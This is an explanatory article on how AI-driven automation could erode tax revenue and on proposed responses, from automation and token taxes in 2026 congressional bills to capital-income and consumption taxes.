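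According to the Brookings working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit by about 5 percent of GDP by 2036. Higher interest rates, support for displaced workers, longer lives, military spending and the shift toward capital income could offset more than half of that reduction. The Windfall Trust simulated six scenarios for an average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Total tax revenue over ten years ranged from roughly unchanged to 15 percent lower, before any spending on displaced workers.

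### How far would the labor share have to fall?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, considers the concern overstated. Its paper *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* estimates how far the labor share would have to fall before tax revenue dropped below its starting level. Starting from a labor share of 57 percent and revenue of $4.7 trillion, a year of normal growth raises revenue to $4.9 trillion. The labor share would have to fall to about 52 percent that year to cancel the increase. It would have to reach 47 percent in the second year and 21 percent by the tenth. ITIF reports that the labor share has fallen by an average of 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years.

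The model overstates the revenue loss in one respect. It subtracts the tax lost on wages but adds nothing for tax on the profits that replace them, so the labor share could fall even further before revenue dropped. However, the benchmark of revenue not falling in dollars is far too easy to meet, because a government can be in serious trouble long before that happens. The rise from $4.7 to $4.9 trillion implies growth of over 4 percent a year, which is about the US rate before adjusting for inflation. After ten years, the government would be collecting the same number of dollars from an economy roughly 50 percent larger, with higher prices and more retirees.

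ITIF's argument also relies on displaced workers moving into new occupations. But research that Dynan and colleagues review shows that workers who lose their jobs often earn less for years afterwards, and that those who lose them to new technology suffer larger long-term losses than others. Ten years after mechanical switches replaced telephone operators, the former operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. In places that lost manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s, employment generally recovered, but almost entirely because new people, rather than the displaced workers, took jobs there.

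Tax revenue, though, doesn't depend on whether the same people return to work, since a newcomer's wage brings in as much tax as an equal wage paid to a former factory worker. The history supports ITIF's view of total employment better than its view of what happens to displaced workers. The government may have to support those workers even after employment recovers.

*Automation and Taxation* (Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis, 2021) provides direct evidence on revenue from 19 European countries between 1995 and 2016. It compares tax revenue with the number of industrial robots, and the value of computing and communications equipment, per hour worked. Until 2007, countries where robots spread faster tended to collect less tax. Taxes on capital showed the clearest decline, contrary to what Calo's question would suggest, and taxes on goods made up a growing share of revenue. The paper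 finds no link between robots and tax revenue after 2008. It concludes that looking only at a technology's early years can exaggerate the threat to public finances.

This finding is somewhat reassuring, but less than it appears. The estimates hold each country's total wages and capital income constant, so they miss the loss at issue here, which is the revenue a government loses when robots reduce wages. The later period also includes the financial crisis and has only 171 yearly observations, too few to rule out a modest effect.

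The US labor share is now falling faster than ITIF's long-run average. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the economy, according to Commerce Department figures in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits reached a record share.

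The 49.6 percent figure can't be compared directly with ITIF's 52 percent threshold, because ITIF uses a different measure of the labor share, which stood at 57 percent in 2023. Rates of change are easier to compare. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) uses a third measure and reports that the labor share was 1.6 percent lower in the third quarter than a year earlier. ITIF's first-year threshold requires a fall of almost 9 percent. None of these figures shows how much of the decline AI has caused.

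The income that workers no longer receive does not all go to shareholders, either. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, also for ITIF, compares early 2015 with early 2026. Wages and salaries rose 68 percent and after-tax corporate profits 113 percent, but dividends and interest rose only 52 percent. Companies kept most of the added profit. Long finds this reassuring because companies can invest the money, but it is less reassuring for the tax base, because shareholders can put off paying tax on those earnings. Long also points to rental income, which rose 92 percent, but part of that is the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, which the federal government does not tax. Taxes on production and imports, including tariffs, rose 87 percent, however, and that money went straight to governments.

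### The cost of supporting displaced workers

Displacement can increase public spending as well as reduce revenue. In May 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale estimated both effects together, assuming that AI raises productivity growth to 2.5 percent a year, from 1.8 percent over the past decade. *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, 2026) reports that 2.5 percent was the median forecast in a survey of economists. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that if everyone who loses a job finds another, federal debt in 2035 would be 100.3 percent of GDP, about the same as today. Without the AI boom, it would be 118 percent.

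If people leave the labor force instead, debt depends on how much support the government gives them. With $5,500 a year for each displaced worker, about what the government now spends on each unemployed person, debt reaches 108 percent of GDP. With roughly $42,000, the average value of retirement benefits, it reaches 112 percent. Most of the deterioration therefore occurs even without generous support, but even with that support, debt is lower than it would be without the boom. This result depends on the productivity growth, because if AI displaced the same people without it, the government would have the same support costs and less income to tax.

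Supporting a displaced worker can cost the government far more than the tax it loses. The $60,000 job in the worked example brought in $14,200 a year in tax. Paying its former holder $42,000 would cost about three times as much.

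## Would a tax on robots or AI repair the tax base?

A government might tax robots or AI to replace lost revenue, to discourage automation that gains society little, or to pay for help for displaced workers. These aims often conflict. Suppose that replacing a team with software would raise a firm's profit from $100,000 to $110,000. A 30 percent tax on profits would leave the firm $70,000 with the team and $77,000 with the software. The firm would still automate, because the tax reduces the profit from either option by the same percentage, and the government would collect $33,000. A $12,000 charge on the software would make the firm keep the team, so the charge would raise nothing. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical paper on excessive automation, also distinguishes between a tax on profits and a charge on automation.

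### Automation that saves almost nothing

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) makes the most detailed case for discouraging some automation. It puts the effective tax rate on labor at 25.5 percent, or 33.5 percent if it includes the benefits people lose when they take a job. The effective rate on capital is the share of an investment's return that goes to tax, so if a machine returns 5 percent and investors keep 4.5 percent, the rate is 10 percent. The rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform, partly because firms could write off their purchases faster.

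This gap matters most for tasks that people and machines do at nearly the same cost. Suppose a worker costs the employer $50,000 a year and a machine costs $49,000. The firm saves $1,000 by automating, but $12,750 of the worker's cost was tax, which is government revenue rather than a cost to society. Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that a job is worth 15 percent more to a worker than the next best alternative, because studies find that people who lose a job permanently lose 5 to 25 percent of their earnings. After both adjustments, the worker's time costs society only about $31,700. Unless the worker finds something equally valuable to do, automating the job wastes about $17,000, less whatever tax the machine's cost includes.

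They propose an automation tax, an extra tax on using machines for tasks that people could still do at similar cost. If other taxes stay at their 2010s levels, the best rate in the model is 10.15 percent. Firms would then automate a task only if the machine cut its cost by more than 10.15 percent, so the machine in the example would have to cost less than $44,925. Employment would rise by 1.14 percent, and output would fall by 0.1 percent because machines barely outperformed people at the affected tasks.

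| | 2010s taxes | Automation tax added | Automation tax and lower labor tax | Optimal taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on labor | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.9% | 18.2% |
| Tax on equipment and software | 10% | 10% | 10% | 26.7% |
| Automation tax | None | 10.15% | 13.07% | None |
| Change in employment | – | +1.14% | +1.96% | +4.02% |
| Labor share | 56.0% | 57.9% | 58.5% | 56.8% |
| Change in revenue | – | +1.41% | 0 | 0 |

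With optimal taxes on labor and capital, employment rises more than three times as much as with an automation tax alone. An automation tax is then unnecessary in the main model, because firms already face the true costs of people and machines. It is a substitute policy for governments that can't correct the tax rates on labor and capital. In an extension of the model, Acemoglu and colleagues find that the government may need to redirect innovation even after correcting those rates, if past tax policy has pushed research too far toward automation.

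The automation tax would collect nothing in this model, because firms would leave all the taxed tasks to people. The 1.41 percent increase in revenue comes from taxing the extra workers. On federal revenue of $4.7 trillion, that would be about $66 billion a year, or 3 percent of the deficit the CBO expects in 2030. The tax would also do little to discourage firms from using very cheap AI, since software that does a $50,000 task for $5,000 easily passes the 10.15 percent test.

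### Is capital taxed too lightly?

The optimal tax rates on capital and labor depend on how much the supply of each responds to taxes. For capital, the optimal rate *t* satisfies *t*/(1 − *t*) = *m*/*ε*, where *m* reflects how much the government needs revenue and *ε* is the supply elasticity, the percentage by which people supply more capital when the share they keep after tax rises by 1 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues set *ε* at 0.65. With *m* at about 0.236, the optimal rate is 27 percent. For labor, *ε* is 0.7, and the formula also subtracts 0.115 from the right side because employment is already too low, which gives an optimal rate of 18 percent.

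Several economists who discussed the paper at Brookings thought its elasticity of 0.65 was too low. Eric Zwick cited estimates of 6 to 14. Robert Hall argued that the behavior of typical savers reveals little, since wealthy people supply most capital, and suggested an optimal tax rate of around 10 percent. Capital was taxed at that rate in the 2010s, so if Hall is right, most of the case for taxing it more heavily disappears, though the rate after 2017 would still be too low. Acemoglu replied that the best studies find an elasticity of about 0.7, but he agreed that the evidence is noisy. The paper's conclusion still holds with an elasticity of 1, but that is far below the estimates Zwick cited.

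The Tax Foundation, a Washington research group that favors low taxes on investment, opposes raising taxes on automation. Watson's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers* cites a study of 17 countries in which robots raised wages and productivity without reducing total hours worked, although it found some harm to low-skilled workers. He also cites research that found labor taxes only slightly higher than capital taxes in 2018. But that comparison uses average tax rates, while a firm deciding whether to buy one more machine considers the tax on that machine. Watson explains that an immediate write-off cuts the tax on a break-even investment to zero, which is consistent with the low rates Acemoglu and colleagues found.

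Watson's better argument is that zero is the right rate, because investment makes workers more productive and raises their pay. The Tax Foundation's model predicts that permanently letting businesses write off equipment and research faster would create 230,000 full-time jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that cutting capital taxes creates jobs, but estimate that the cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost $162,851 in revenue per job. Cutting labor taxes by the same amount would have cost $45,954 per job.

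Michel (2026), in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, argues against AI taxes for the libertarian Cato Institute. He puts the top federal rate at about 40 percent for both labor and capital. The capital figure combines the corporate tax with the top rate on dividends, but many shareholders pay far less than that top rate. Michel also argues that labor's share of income has stayed near 70 percent for almost a century. His figure is higher than those in the previous section because it leaves depreciation and production taxes out of total income. The share's stability is good evidence that earlier machines did not destroy the tax base, but it doesn't prove that AI won't.

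### Robot taxes to reduce inequality

Acemoglu and colleagues treat all workers as alike, so their model doesn't address inequality between them. Other economists justify robot taxes on the grounds of inequality. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles support a tax that would last until the routine workers who can no longer change occupations have retired. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning find a case for a small tax because robots widen wage gaps that the income tax can't fully correct.

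Two recent papers extend this work to AI. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models a government that taxes either AI or capital and shares the proceeds equally among everyone. The AI tax can reduce inequality more in the short run, because the model assumes that AI is more unequally distributed than other capital. Both papers concern who gains and loses from AI, and a tax well suited to redistributing those gains need not raise much money.

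### The 2026 proposals

Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the House on August 6. It would tax companies that develop large AI models, modify them or sell access to them. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a company would pay 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever is higher. Both rates would increase if unemployment rose above 5 percent. According to the summary in PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the bill uses the U-4 measure of unemployment, which includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there are no jobs for them.

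The money would pay for a new Work Protection Administration. Casar's press release, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), describes grants to create jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The House referred the bill to two committees, and by late August it had three co-sponsors, all Democrats.

The bill, though known as a token tax, would mostly tax revenue. A company would owe 3 percent of its revenue or 2 percent of the value of its tokens, whichever is greater. If it sells all its tokens at market price, their value equals its revenue, so it owes the 3 percent. The token calculation applies only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, as they might be for a company with many free users.

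At the starting rates, the tax would replace little of the revenue lost to displacement. If the employer of the $60,000 worker from the previous section pays its entire $64,590 saving to an AI supplier that spends half of it on equipment, federal revenue falls by about $7,400 in the first year. A 3 percent tax on the supplier's revenue would raise $1,938, roughly a quarter of that loss. None of it would replace the payroll tax that Social Security and Medicare lose.

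The bill would also discourage little automation, since a 3 percent increase in the price of AI matters only where people and AI cost almost the same. It does more for displaced workers, but paying for one public job at $60,000 would take the tax on about 31 replaced jobs like this one. Higher rates would help if unemployment rose, though they would apply whatever caused the rise, including a recession unrelated to AI.

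Sen. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a broader bill on September 24. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes three taxes on the largest technology companies: one on digital advertising, one on AI use, measured by the data it generates, and one on AI firms' "excess profits". The revenue would go into an AI Horizon Fund, which would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time. The fund would support training, small businesses and unemployment benefits of at least 75 percent of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks. The bill had no co-sponsors when introduced, and Kelly's office gave Roll Call no revenue estimate.

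The $60,000 worker would receive at least $22,500 over those 26 weeks. That would help someone between jobs, but the temporary benefits could still run out before displaced workers find lasting work, as Calo fears.

The tax on excess profits may also raise little at first. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits, but only some of those profits come from AI. The advertising tax could bring in money sooner, although advertising revenue has little to do with how many workers AI displaces.

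Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, would tax AI companies in shares instead of cash. His June bill would impose a one-time tax on those with annual sales above $200 million. The government would own half of each company through a fund that would pay dividends to the public and finance services such as health care. The public would gain if the companies became very profitable, but would also share the risk that they did not.

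OpenAI has proposed taxing the returns from AI, which would be closer to taxing capital income than to taxing tokens. According to Osmonbekov, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered questions about whether they support the taxes proposed in Congress. Those bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Definitions, relocation and useful AI

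Critics of these taxes doubt that tax authorities could define what they are taxing. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* asks what counts as one robot, or one token, when digital units can be divided and rearranged endlessly. Casar answers in The American Prospect that AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. This works for a tax on the value of tokens, but would work less well for a fixed charge per token, because different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and developers could reduce the tax by using fewer, larger ones.

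Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to tax because there may be no sale. Casar's bill would tax the company that deploys such a model, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. Tax officials would have to work out why a company adopted the model, which is especially difficult if the company dismissed nobody but stopped hiring graduates.

The automation tax in Acemoglu and colleagues' model would require even more information. Lawrence Katz, another discussant, doubted that tax authorities could identify which tasks an investment affects. Self-driving trucks might look like automation that displaces drivers for a small saving, yet cheaper transport could create new markets and local delivery jobs. Zwick expected companies to relabel their investments. Consultants already help firms reclassify parts of buildings as equipment to get faster write-offs.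 Acemoglu agreed that more thought was needed about whether the tax was practical, and said that if it proved unworkable, governments could still reduce capital subsidies and cut payroll taxes.

South Korea avoided most of these problems in 2017 by reducing an existing tax break for automation equipment. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) cites an evaluation suggesting that the policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

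The United States already has a mild tax on layoffs, because employers pay higher unemployment insurance taxes when more of their former staff claim benefits. Muresianu argues in the Tax Foundation's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* that this makes firms reluctant to hire, particularly people changing careers. If AI mainly reduces hiring, as the payroll data in the second section suggest, a heavier layoff tax could reduce it further.

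AI companies might also move abroad. Ostertag (2026) argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that a tax on computing power would drive investment to other countries and do little to protect workers or the tax base. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that AI be taxed where customers use it instead of where the computers are. An American firm would then pay the same tax whether its AI ran in Texas or Ireland. But the firm could still send the work to a foreign contractor that uses untaxed AI. Katz raised a related problem with automation taxes, citing evidence from France that automation increased employment in industries facing foreign competition.

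A token tax also applies equally to an employer that replaces its staff and a laboratory looking for a new drug. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, add that when businesses use AI to make other products, the tax raises prices across the economy. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, would avoid this by taxing consumer chatbots and exempting AI that businesses use in production. That makes economic sense, but it would exempt the employers that replace workers with AI, so the tax would raise revenue without slowing displacement.

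### Taxing capital income or consumption

Gordon and Patel of the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, prefer broader taxes on capital income to a tax on robots or AI. Congress could raise the corporate and capital gains rates, or stop heirs from avoiding tax on gains that built up before they inherited. These changes would tax AI profits wherever they arise, without requiring lawmakers to define a robot or a token.

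The possible revenue is also much larger. Gordon and Patel point out that in the most disruptive scenario from Dynan and colleagues, taxing AI's gains at ordinary rates would bring federal debt below its current share of GDP. That calculation assumes that the higher tax doesn't reduce investment, which depends on the disputed question of how strongly capital responds to taxes.

A tax would discourage less investment if it applied only to profits above the return that investors need. A company that would build a data center for a 6 percent return will still build it if the government taxes only what it earns beyond 6 percent. Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing such excess returns, and Watson also prefers this to taxing ordinary investment returns, which is a rare point of agreement. However, tax authorities find it hard to tell the two kinds of profit apart.

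For the near future, Korinek and Lockwood want consumption taxes to replace labor taxes as the main source of revenue. If $10 moves from a worker to a shareholder, a tax on spending collects the same amount once the shareholder spends the money. Michel and Muresianu also favor consumption taxes. Muresianu suggests a value-added tax, which businesses collect at each stage of production and consumers ultimately pay. The United States is the only developed country without one.

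The drawback is that wealthy people save more of their income, so they would pay later, if at all, while poorer people pay almost immediately. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing each person's income minus savings, at rates that rise with the amount spent. They oppose taxing robots or computing power at this stage and compare it to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. (Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's economic advisory council.)

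In the extreme case mentioned earlier, in which AI systems run AI companies, human spending would be a small part of the economy, and a tax on it would miss most of the growth. Korinek and Lockwood would instead tax the resources that AI systems accumulate, including those that never appear as accounting profits. The best rate would depend on how long people were willing to wait, because a higher tax would give them more to spend now but leave less to grow.
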